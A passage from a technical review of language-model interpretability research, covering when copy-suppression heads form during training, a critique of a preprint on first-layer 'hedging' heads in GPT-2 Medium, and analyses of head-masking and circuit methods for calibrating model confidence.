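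The transplant also shows that the model at step 2,000 already supplied enough of the information that the final head needs. *Detection Without Suppression*, an earlier workshop version of the study, reports related evidence. During the dip, a simple classifier could tell from the activations at the second mention whether the name was repeated, with 99% accuracy. (It managed about 89% on a randomly initialised model, so training had added less than the figure suggests.)

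Other components also developed late. The workshop version reports that S-inhibition heads, which eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers, had no large effect during the dip. If these heads steer the name movers' attention, as they do in GPT-2 Small, the recovery did not come only from heads that lower logits. In Pythia-410M, transplanting L12H12 together with eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share recovered from 67.9% to 88.1%.

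### Dating copying and suppression

The copying and suppression experiments use different interventions, so their dates for when copying and suppression form are hard to compare. Dahiya and Blondin so ran one intervention on both kinds of head in the separately trained model. They used the 12 copying heads and a new set of 15 suppressing heads, chosen at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they replaced one set's outputs with outputs from a prompt that had a different name at the first mention, then measured the correct name's lead over the two competing names.

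The copying heads were already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, so copying could have started before then. The suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. That result is for the 15 heads together, and it isn't comparable with L8H9's rise by step 3,000, which comes from another training run and a different measure.

Dahiya and Blondin's method of choosing heads favours this order. They picked the copying heads because those heads did harm at the low point, and the suppressing heads because those helped at the end. Other heads could have suppressed the repeated name early on and then changed roles, and a search that starts from the finished model would miss them.

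Heads often change function during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head separately at successive checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early, but the heads responsible for it changed substantially afterwards, and some of the dominant ones lost the induction pattern. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The same head is among the 21 that Dahiya and Blondin identified at the low point, and the whole copying set in that model later became useful.

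Any early suppression must have been too weak to outweigh copying, because the models fell below 50%. The scan at the low point replaced every head, so it could also show which heads were already helping, but Dahiya and Blondin used it only to choose the harmful ones.

### Other models and tasks

Two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford show a similar delay. At step 1,500, both preferred the wrong name, and replacing the head that would later suppress that name most strongly changed the logit difference by only about −0.002. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. Each model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but the experiment doesn't test the shared-embedding explanation because the results don't show whether the heads first attended from each token to itself.

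A factual task gave the same pattern. The prompt stated the capitals of two countries and then returned to the first country, and the model had to give that country's capital instead of the one stated more recently. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000, then recovered to finish at 92%. The head that later suppressed the wrong capital had almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test for copying heads on this task.

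They also trained small models from scratch. In one experiment, 90–98% of the examples required the model to repeat the last symbol, and the rest required a different answer when the first and last symbols matched. All ten runs fell below chance on the exceptions, so a common copying rule with rarer exceptions is enough to cause a dip. Two other models, trained only on web text, came to favour the repeated name but never developed a strong preference for the correct one. Training on ordinary text can therefore produce this harmful preference, but these two runs don't show what makes suppression follow.

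### Comparing the results with the explanations

Copying develops before suppression, which supports the copying explanation, though McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying, and Dahiya and Blondin found that they form later. A delay makes sense if suppression becomes useful only once there are copies to correct, but Dahiya and Blondin say their analysis doesn't explain why copying develops first.

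Suppression could also form second under the overconfidence explanation, because a model has to become confident before it can be overconfident. On the names task, the repeated name's probability at the dip was only 2.4%, far below the range where extra confidence stops helping, which counts against this explanation. But L8H9 learned from ordinary text, where the model may already have been giving some copied tokens very high probabilities.

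Dahiya and Blondin measured logit differences, accuracy and the whole model's loss, but not entropy or calibration. They also didn't measure how much L8H9 itself lowered the loss on ordinary text as it formed, which is what training would respond to. To help test both explanations, researchers could transplant the final head into the step-2,000 model and find the tokens of web text on which the loss falls most. Under the overconfidence explanation, these should be tokens where the model had been nearly certain of a wrong answer, while under the copying explanation they should be wrong copies at any level of confidence.

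It is also unclear whether L8H9 responds to the copying heads. Nine of the 21 copying heads in Pythia-160M are in layer 8 or later, so L8H9 can't read their output. The other 12 come earlier, but Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether removing them stops L8H9 from attending to the repeated name. They found that its attention depends partly on the first MLP, through intermediate components they didn't identify.

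Changing how much a model copies during training would be a more direct test. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes close to this with HAPAX, a training method that leaves a model with fewer and weaker induction heads. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token after an earlier match, six lowered the correct token's logit in the HAPAX model, compared with two in the ordinarily trained model. If suppression forms only in response to strong copying, weaker copying should have produced less of it. However, this result doesn't measure how strongly the heads suppress, and HAPAX may encourage suppression in other ways.

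Finally, L8H9 is a different kind of head from GPT-2 Small's negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help on the names task. Both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the one that appears more often. Heads that work against the right answer may therefore form at a different time from L8H9.

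## Judging the claim that first-layer heads make GPT-2 Medium hedge

The suppressing heads described so far sit in the middle or near the end of a model, where earlier components have already made a prediction. *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability*, an October 2025 preprint by an independent researcher, makes a broader claim, that three first-layer heads in GPT-2 Medium (0:2, 0:4 and 0:7) make the model hedge instead of giving factual answers when it is uncertain. Removing these heads reportedly improves calibration, whereas McDougall and colleagues argue that the presence of L10H7 improves it.

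### The experiment and its results

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads. The author tested it on four sets of prompts, or probes, covering facts, negation, counterfactuals and logic. According to version 1.0 of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability*, these probes look at single tokens, and the ablation sets the heads' outputs to zero. Removing all three heads had these effects:

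| Measure | Change without the three heads |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | Up by 0.40 to 0.85 across the four probes |
| ECE | Down from 0.122 to 0.091 |
| Brier score and NLL | Both better |
| Entropy | Down by 2.4 to 3.8 nats |

Raising the logit difference by 0.40 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.5, and raising it by 0.85 multiplies them by 2.3. The author also reports gains on answers that span several tokens.

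Path patching suggested that about 67% of head 0:2's effect passes through a path from layer 0 to layer 11. The author concludes that the heads push the model early on towards a hedging "attractor", a state that later layers don't fully undo.

The author found a similar pair in Mistral-7B, heads 0:22 and 0:23, and an "anti-suppressor" that opposes the pair on logic tasks. The paired heads share keys and values, because Mistral-7B uses grouped-query attention with four heads per group, so they are not entirely separate findings. The test in Pythia was for a different effect, dampening the variance of activations, and it found components early in the network that do this strongly. A component can dampen variance without flattening the next-token distribution or weakening the right answer, so the Pythia result is only loosely related to the main claim.

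The author ran several useful checks. The three heads' effects exceeded the 99th percentile for random sets of heads, and the entropy change was larger than for random first-layer heads (p < 0.02). The author also resampled the prompts to get bootstrap intervals. Version 5 of *Layer-0 Suppressors Ground Hallucination Inevitability* covered short prompts on Mac hardware, and version 6 repeated the GPT-2 experiments on Nvidia's CUDA platform.

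The author also steered the model along a direction that the heads write. The logit difference and ECE changed smoothly with steering strength, and performance on the other probes did not get worse. This is good evidence that the direction affects both measures. General damage is a less likely explanation here than when three heads are zeroed, because small steering changes keep the model closer to its normal state.

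### Flatter probabilities and hedging in text

All of these results concern the probabilities of tokens. To support a claim about hedging in text, they would have to predict whether the model writes "perhaps" or declines to answer, and they may not. Suppose that only four tokens could follow "The capital of France is":

| Token | Probability with the heads | Probability without them |
|---|---|---|
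| " Paris" | 40% | 24% |
| " Rome" | 15% | 5% |
| " perhaps" | 5% | 6% |
| " the" | 40% | 65% |

In this invented example, removing the heads makes the model less likely to answer " Paris" and slightly more likely to continue with " perhaps". However, the logit difference between " Paris" and " Rome" rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the entropy falls from 1.17 to 0.94 nats, so by both measures the model hedges less.

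Something like this happened in Pythia-6.9B. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened its fact-favouring heads, many of the lost answers became "the" or "also". Comparing two candidate answers would miss this change.

The size of the entropy change is another reason to look at the other tokens. Entropy can't be negative, so where it fell by 3.8 nats, the intact model's entropy must have been at least 3.8 nats, which is the entropy of an even spread over about 45 tokens. Baroni and colleagues measured an average of only 2.86 nats for GPT-2 Medium on ordinary text, so a fall of 2.4 to 3.8 nats would remove most or all of that average.

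A modest rise in the logit difference probably doesn't account for such a large fall in entropy. The logits of both candidate answers may have risen relative to the rest of the vocabulary, a common word may have taken most of the probability, or the final normalisation may have sharpened the whole distribution. Comparing the right answer's probability over the full vocabulary and the most likely token before and after the ablation would distinguish these cases.

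### What a first-layer head can respond to

"Hedging under uncertainty" implies that the heads act more strongly when the model can't recall the answer. A first-layer head has little information about this, because it reads only the token and position embeddings, before any MLP has run and before later layers can retrieve a fact such as the capital of France. It could respond to words that often accompany uncertainty, such as rare names, but it can't detect whether recall has failed.

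The heads could also flatten every prediction by a similar amount. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation would help to test this. If zero ablation changed the logit difference and entropy but mean ablation hardly did, the effect would come mainly from a constant output that the later layers depend on, not from a response to uncertainty.

First-layer heads are also the easiest to study from their weights, because their input is limited. A table of the tokens head 0:2 attends to, and what it outputs for each, would show whether it responds specifically to words associated with uncertainty.

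### Damage to the rest of the model

Every later layer receives the output of the first-layer heads. The first MLP also takes it as input, and in GPT-2 Small the later layers seem to rely on that MLP's output more than on the original embeddings. Zeroing three first-layer heads could therefore change how the model represents words in general. Huang's ablations of early heads in GPT-2 Small hurt both copying and arithmetic, which suggests that such broad damage is possible.

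Some evidence suggests that not every component needs the first-layer heads. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* examines L1H5, the head in GPT-2 Small that avoids attending to copies of the current word. L1H5's input has four parts: the token embedding, the position embedding, the first layer's attention output and the first MLP's output. Replacing each part with its average showed that only the token embedding and the first MLP's output affected how well the head attended to related words. First-layer heads could still influence L1H5 through the first MLP, and other heads may depend on first-layer heads more than L1H5 does.

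The 67% figure for the path to layer 11 doesn't rule out general damage either. Every effect of a first-layer head on the logits passes through the residual stream at layer 11, at some position. If the patch replaced the stream itself, a high share is unsurprising, and would be at layers 10 and 12 too. A much lower share at those layers, or a large effect through layer 11's attention heads and MLP alone, would be better evidence of a route specific to layer 11.

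Measuring the loss on ordinary text after removing the heads would help to distinguish a specific function from general damage. The average loss should rise somewhat under either explanation, because pretraining minimises it and would have weakened heads that made it worse. How the change varies across tokens is more informative. If the heads restrain overconfident predictions, removing them should lower the loss slightly where the model was right and raise it sharply where the model was confidently wrong, as Stolfo and colleagues found for neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. If the ablation damages word representations, the loss should rise on many kinds of tokens, including function words and punctuation, which have little to do with facts.

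The random-head baselines partly address this concern, since removing random heads doesn't have the same effect. But removing a first-layer head with a large output could do much more damage than removing a random one, so the controls should match the chosen heads in output size and in their effect on ordinary text.

There are 560 ways to pick three heads from a layer of 16. If the author picked the three that most raised the logit difference on the prompts used for the final test, they would be above the 99th percentile by construction. Choosing the heads on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half avoids this.

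### The calibration result

Removing the heads lowers ECE by 0.031. This drop could be due to chance, depending on the number of prompts. With ten equally full bins spread evenly from 0 to 1, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.09 on 120 prompts and about 0.03 on 1,000. Fewer prompts could still be enough if the bootstrap interval for the difference in ECE excludes zero.

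The better Brier score and NLL make it less likely that the choice of bins explains the result. They are not independent evidence of better calibration, though, because both also improve when the model simply becomes better at picking the right answer. If the scores compare only two candidates, NLL on each prompt is

$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-\text{LD}}\bigr),$$

where LD is the logit difference. Raising LD from 1.0 to 1.6 lowers the NLL from 0.31 to 0.18, so heads chosen for their effect on LD would tend to improve NLL automatically.

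The entropy and calibration results must also be consistent with each other. If removing the heads makes the model more confident and lowers ECE, then either the intact model was underconfident on these prompts or the removal also raised accuracy. If the model was underconfident, the same ablation would worsen calibration on text where it is already overconfident.

### The theorem on hallucination

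The word "inevitability" in the preprint's title refers to a theorem about hallucinations (plausible but false statements) that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The preprint presents the three heads as the mechanism behind the theorem's result.

The theorem compares generating text with a classification task. Divide all plausible responses into a set of errors $E$ and a set of valid responses $V$, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The task mixes valid responses from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors and asks which are valid. Any language model can do this task: count a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the model misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the responses this way ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in its own output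 satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the gap between how often the model produces responses to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and how often those same responses occur in the training distribution.

For a question about a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid to wrong responses, $|V|/|E|$, is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of the responses and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17% of what it generates must be wrong.

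The theorem depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to whole responses, so it doesn't imply anything about particular heads. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't rely on transformers or next-word prediction. Two models with the same output probabilities have the same bound, even if one of them has no attention heads. Searching for hedging heads therefore can't test the theorem.

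The closest link is their argument for why $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. They multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the total is 1. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the training loss with respect to $s$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training should find it if the model is flexible enough. Negative heads or entropy neurons could help with this rescaling, but so could other components in any layer.

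The reported results don't illustrate the theorem either. Other things being equal, a smaller $\delta$, meaning better calibration, raises the minimum error rate, while the preprint reports better calibration together with a stronger preference for facts. These are compatible because $\delta$ and ECE are different measures and the theorem sets only a minimum. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, that minimum is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong, and removing a first-layer head can't recover birthdays that were missing from that text.

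Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) lists it among common misconceptions. A model could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem treats "I don't know" as a valid response. A flat distribution over dates is very different from that response, because sampling from an even spread over 365 birthdays gives a definite and wrong date 364 times out of 365. Flattening in this sense can produce more hallucinations.

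The preprint's author predicts that reinforcement learning from human feedback strengthens and redirects the first-layer heads. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a pressure against hedging. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so selecting models by accuracy favours guessing. Post-trained models also tend to be more overconfident than base models, whereas stronger flattening alone would make them less confident. Other changes during post-training could outweigh the flattening, so testing the prediction requires measuring the same heads before and after post-training.

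### Comparison with L10H7

The name "suppressor" makes these heads sound similar to L10H7, but the two claims have little in common:

| | L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | Heads 0:2, 0:4 and 0:7 in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Second-to-last of 12 layers | First of 24 layers |
| What it can read | Predictions from earlier layers | Tokens and their positions |
| Proposed function | Lowers predicted tokens that are already in the text | Flattens the distribution and weakens factual answers |
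| Main route to the output | Direct | Through later layers |
| Entropy after removal | Lower | Lower by 2.4 to 3.8 nats |
| Calibration after removal | Probably more overconfident | ECE falls from 0.122 to 0.091 |

The first-layer heads can't perform copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it, because no earlier component has predicted a token for them to suppress. The evidence for L10H7 also includes weight tables and interventions on its input, which connect that input to the tokens the head suppresses. The reported path and steering tests show that the first-layer heads influence the output, but they don't identify what triggers that influence.

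The opposite effects on calibration could both be real, because the L10H7 result comes from web text and the other from short probes, where the model may be underconfident. A fairer comparison would use the same model and texts for both, and GPT-2 Medium is suitable because McDougall and colleagues found two strong candidates for copy suppression in it. Researchers could remove those heads and the three first-layer heads in turn and measure ECE on both the probes and web text.

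### An experiment to decide the question

A direct test would let the model write freely and count how often it hedges and how often it is right. It could work as follows:

1. Choose the heads on one set of prompts, then fix the choice and use new prompts for everything else.
2. Generate answers with the intact model and with the three heads removed, using mean and resample ablation as well as zero ablation.
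3. Repeat this with control sets of first-layer heads that have similar output sizes and raise the loss on ordinary text by a similar amount.
4. Add a second control, the intact model at a lower temperature, chosen so that its average entropy matches that of the ablated model.
5. Have raters who don't know which model wrote an answer mark it as correct, wrong or an abstention, and separately mark hedging phrases such as "probably" or "I think".

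The temperature control matters because sampling at a lower temperature can make answers more accurate by itself, because it picks unlikely tokens less often. If lowering the temperature has the same effect as removing the heads, we need not suppose that the heads control hedging in particular.

Accuracy alone would not reveal a change in hedging. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

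A real tradeoff between factual answers and hedging also shows up in these three categories. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong and correct answers in every model. If the first-layer heads cause such a tradeoff, removing them should make abstentions and hedging phrases rarer and correct answers more common. Removing the matched controls should not have these effects.

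The experiment would need about 1,350 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hedging from 10% of answers to 7%. Even that many may not be enough, because GPT-2 Medium is a base model that was never trained to answer questions or admit ignorance, so it may rarely hedge. Running the same test on heads 0:22 and 0:23 in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B would be more likely to reveal any effect on hedging, although those heads may have changed during post-training.

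## Switching off heads to reduce overconfidence in larger models

Negative heads suppress a model's leading prediction, so removing them usually makes the model more confident. To make a model less confident, researchers instead weaken components that support its leading answer. Ren and colleagues did this for answer probabilities with CoCHI (class-oriented causal head intervention), which switches off a few heads in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Tianyi Zhao and colleagues looked for components that inflate the confidence a model states as a number.

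Both groups report lower expected calibration error (ECE). But in an overconfident model, lowering confidence on every answer also reduces ECE, and temperature scaling can do that by fitting a single temperature to the outputs, without changing any heads. If an intervention repairs a cause of overconfidence, confidence should fall on wrong answers and stay high on right ones.

### Causal head gating

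CoCHI adapts a method that Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Causal Head Gating*. They train a gate $G_h$ to scale each head's output, minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the text $y$ that should follow prompt $x$. The second term uses $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to keep the term small. It favors open gates when $\lambda$ is positive and closed gates when $\lambda$ is negative.

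Training starts with $\lambda = 0$ and then splits into two runs, one with each sign. A head that matters for the task keeps roughly the same gate in both runs, while the gate of an idle head goes wherever the penalty pushes it. CoCHI uses the same two runs but attaches different names to the patterns:

| Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Name in causal head gating | Name in CoCHI |
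|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating | Facilitating |
| Low | Low | Interfering | Irrelevant |
| High | Low | Irrelevant | Interfering |

Nam and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using grammar, common-sense and maths tasks. The correct text became less likely when they closed the gates of facilitating heads and more likely when they closed the gates of interfering heads.

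However, the heads' roles changed with the random seed. Across ten seeds, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering at least once, but at most 1.3% of heads in any model and task interfered in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or hinder depending on which other heads are active, and they recommend fitting the gates several times.

### How CoCHI chooses heads

Ren and colleagues apply the gates to four-option questions as follows:

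1. Sort the model's answers into four classes, by whether they are right or wrong and whether their confidence is at least 0.5.
2. Take up to ten examples from each class, so at most 40 per question set. For each class, train gates to reproduce the model's own answers, including the wrong ones.
3. List the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers, and add those that don't facilitate confident right answers.
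4. Rank the listed heads by the larger of their two final gate values, and set the outputs of the top few to zero on every question.

The last step can be applied without knowing whether an answer is right, because the same heads stay off for every input. The main text recommends switching off 6 to 8 heads, but the appendix gives 10 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 8 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Ren and colleagues tried every number from 1 to 20 and chose the one with the lowest ECE among those that lowered accuracy by at most 1%.

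The paper's description of the two training runs conflicts with its formula. In the text, a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates closed, but in the printed formula it pushes them open, as in the original method. The names in the table follow the text. If the code follows the formula instead, an "interfering" head would be one whose gate closes when pushed open and opens when pushed closed, which should be rare.

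Neither problem changes which heads CoCHI switches off. A head counts as facilitating only if both gates are at least 0.5, and the ranking uses the larger of the two, so swapping the runs gives the same list. The ranking is a bigger concern. The penalty stops pushing a gate open at about 0.98, so many of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads could have nearly equal scores, and small differences would determine which ten are removed.

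### CoCHI compared with temperature scaling

The table covers 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. In each cell, the first number is for temperature scaling and the second for CoCHI. MedMCQA and MedQA contain medical exam questions, while OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions.

| Model and questions | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.057, 0.049 | 0.194, 0.174 | 0.521, 0.517 | 60.1, 61.2 |
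| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.056, 0.037 | 0.214, 0.211 | 0.617, 0.606 | 57.5, 57.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, OpenBookQA | 0.062, 0.052 | 0.185, 0.173 | 0.578, 0.507 | 68.3, 67.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MedQA | 0.120, 0.096 | 0.175, 0.170 | 0.560, 0.507 | 73.6, 73.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.035, 0.033 | 0.072, 0.068 | 0.238, 0.227 | 87.9, 90.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.066, 0.060 | 0.168, 0.165 | 0.506, 0.498 | 66.5, 67.3 |
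| Gemma-2-9B, MedMCQA | 0.056, 0.038 | 0.212, 0.207 | 0.611, 0.598 | 56.1, 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, OpenBookQA | 0.069, 0.043 | 0.185, 0.184 | 0.541, 0.535 | 60.8, 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MedQA | 0.178, 0.172 | 0.183, 0.169 | 0.511, 0.508 | 77.1, 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | 0.058, 0.056 | 0.064, 0.055 | 0.470, 0.231 | 91.7, 93.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.090, 0.085 | 0.197, 0.194 | 0.575, 0.565 | 59.9, 61.0 |
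| Mistral-7B, MedMCQA | 0.060, 0.038 | 0.225, 0.215 | 0.642, 0.617 | 48.7, 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B, SciQ | 0.076, 0.073 | 0.094, 0.090 | 0.306, 0.303 | 86.7, 87.7 |

CoCHI has lower ECE, Brier score and NLL than temperature scaling in every row. Temperature scaling never changes the model's answer, so its accuracy is the same as the unmodified model's. CoCHI's accuracy ranges from 1.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher than that.

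The advantage in ECE is small, with a median of 0.008, and the two methods' reported ranges (the mean plus or minus the spread) overlap in 12 of the 13 rows. CoCHI's consistent lead is still some evidence in its favour, but the search over 20 mask sizes picked the one with the lowest ECE, which would favour CoCHI if the search used the test questions.

Temperature scaling may also have done worse here than it could. On MedQA it left Gemma-2-9B with an ECE of 0.178. A well-fitted temperature can usually bring average confidence close to accuracy, so an error this large suggests a poor fit. The timing comparison used 40 calibration examples per method. If the main experiments also used 40, the fitted temperatures would be noisy.

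The choice of confidence threshold also matters more than the gap between the methods. On MMLU with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Ren and colleagues tried six thresholds for separating high from low confidence:

| Threshold | ECE with CoCHI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 59.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 60.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.067 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 61.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.071 | 58.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.070 | 59.3 |

Temperature scaling's ECE on these questions was 0.057, lower than CoCHI's at four of the six thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, every answer counts as confident, because the top answer of four always has a probability of at least 0.25. The classes then only separate right answers from wrong ones. CoCHI still reached the second-lowest ECE at this threshold, so its success on MMLU doesn't seem to depend on singling out overconfident errors.

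### Whether the masked heads cause overconfident errors

Ren and colleagues also tested other ways of choosing heads on MMLU:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All that facilitate confident wrong answers | 20.4 | 0.475 |
| All that don't facilitate confident right answers | 23.9 | 0.152 |
| Only the "interfering" heads for confident right answers | 42.7 | 0.069 |
| Everything on the combined list | 21.9 | 0.385 |
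| Random heads, same number | 21.1 | 0.433 |
| CoCHI's top-ranked heads | 61.2 | 0.049 |

Guessing would score 25%. Switching off all the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers therefore destroys the model's ability to answer the questions. This makes sense because the gates are trained to reproduce wrong answers, and to do that the model still has to read the question, compare the options and output a letter. It presumably uses many of the same heads to produce a right answer.

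To find heads specific to wrong answers, researchers could use a contrastive version of the gates that Nam and colleagues developed. It trains one set of gates to keep performance on one kind of example and lose it on another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{keep}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{forget}).$$

They used it to separate following an instruction from inferring a task from examples. In one case, a model kept 92% accuracy on forming plurals when given examples, but fell from 98% to 0% when given an instruction. A closer test of the claim behind CoCHI would be whether a model can keep its confident right answers while forgetting its confident wrong ones.

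The random baseline probably matches one of CoCHI's larger masks in size, not its final mask. Removing ten random heads out of 1,024 is unlikely to push accuracy below chance, since Nam and colleagues found most heads irrelevant on their common-sense task. A fair control would draw many random sets of up to 20 heads and pick the best by the same search, to show how often random removal does as well as CoCHI.

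The strongest evidence that CoCHI's effect is selective comes from separating right answers with low confidence from wrong answers with high confidence. Compared with the unmodified model, CoCHI reduced ECE for the right answers (by about 0.10 on MMLU and 0.09 on MedMCQA) and, by less, for the wrong ones. ECE is 1 minus the average confidence among right answers, and equals the average confidence among wrong answers. So unless the answers changed, confidence must have risen in the first group and fallen in the second. A single temperature couldn't do both, because it moves all top-answer confidences in the same direction.

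However, any random change in confidence would tend to have this effect. The two groups contain answers on which the unmodified model was unusually unsure or unusually sure, so random changes would raise confidence in the first group and lower it in the second. Random changes should also lower confidence on confident right answers, but Ren and colleagues report that ECE for those answers rose by less than 0.015. This favours a selective effect, although they tuned the method's penalty to keep that number small.

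### Components that inflate stated confidence

CoCHI changes the probabilities of answer letters, which can differ widely from the confidence a model states. Zhao and colleagues studied stated confidence in two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answers a question and, in a second step, rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

A generated number is hard to trace back through a network, so they replaced it with a difference between logits at the position where the rating begins:

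$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}} \ell_{c} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}} \ell_{c}.$$

TSLD stands for target-set logit difference. $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of high ratings (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99), $\mathcal{L}$ is a set of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30), and $\ell_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$. When the researchers changed the answer in the prompt, the change in TSLD correlated with the change in the stated rating (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

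To find the components responsible, they took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one. They kept the cases where this made TSLD fall sharply, meaning that the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one. For each connection between two components, they multiplied the change in the first component's output by the sensitivity of TSLD to the second component's input, averaged over five steps between the two prompts. This estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference in TSLD without the need to remove connections one at a time.

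Most of the important components were MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the models. In Qwen, the MLPs of layers 30, 35 and 26 had the largest individual effects on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Only a few heads, such as L24H5, ranked highly. In Llama, head L14H3 had the largest effect, followed by the MLP of layer 27 and head L13H18. A method that switches off only heads, such as CoCHI, would miss most of the Qwen circuit.

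Zhao and colleagues checked the circuit in three ways:

- **Keeping only the circuit.** The top 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced more than 70% of the difference in TSLD between the two prompts, and the share levelled off above 85% as more were kept.
- **Removing the circuit.** Cutting the same connections removed 74–79% of TSLD. On PopQA, Qwen's average fell from 10.05 to about 2.1.
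- **Repeating the search.** At least eight of the top ten components in Qwen were the same on PopQA and two other question sets, MMLU and NQOpen. With different wordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten remained.

In Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered TSLD by 8.50 on average. In a further control, replacing it with another plausible wrong answer lowered TSLD by 7.71 and identified the same ten components. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct.

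*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) argues that signals of confidence and correctness are usually spread over many dimensions, and reports that probes using all of them find correctness information that sparse methods miss. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, since a small circuit could write the stated rating even if information about correctness is spread more widely.

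### Effects on calibration

Zhao and colleagues intervened on the top ten components at the position where the rating begins. One intervention, mean ablation, replaced each component's output with its average over prompts containing the substituted right answer. The other, steering, subtracted part of the average difference between the original and substituted prompts:

$$\hat h = h - \alpha\, v_{\text{conf}}.$$

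Here $h$ is a component's output, $v_{\text{conf}}$ is the average difference and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, with the best result among the strengths tested:

| Model and questions | Unmodified | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
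| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

Accuracy can't change, because the intervention begins after the model has answered. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, steering with $\alpha = 0.6$ cut ECE on PopQA to 0.068, compared with 0.647 for the unmodified model. On NQOpen, steering lowered it from 0.626 to 0.109, while mean ablation hardly helped, leaving it at 0.615.

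For four of the six combinations, Zhao and colleagues also fitted standard corrections to the stated ratings, using half of the questions, and tested them on the other half:

| Model and questions | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
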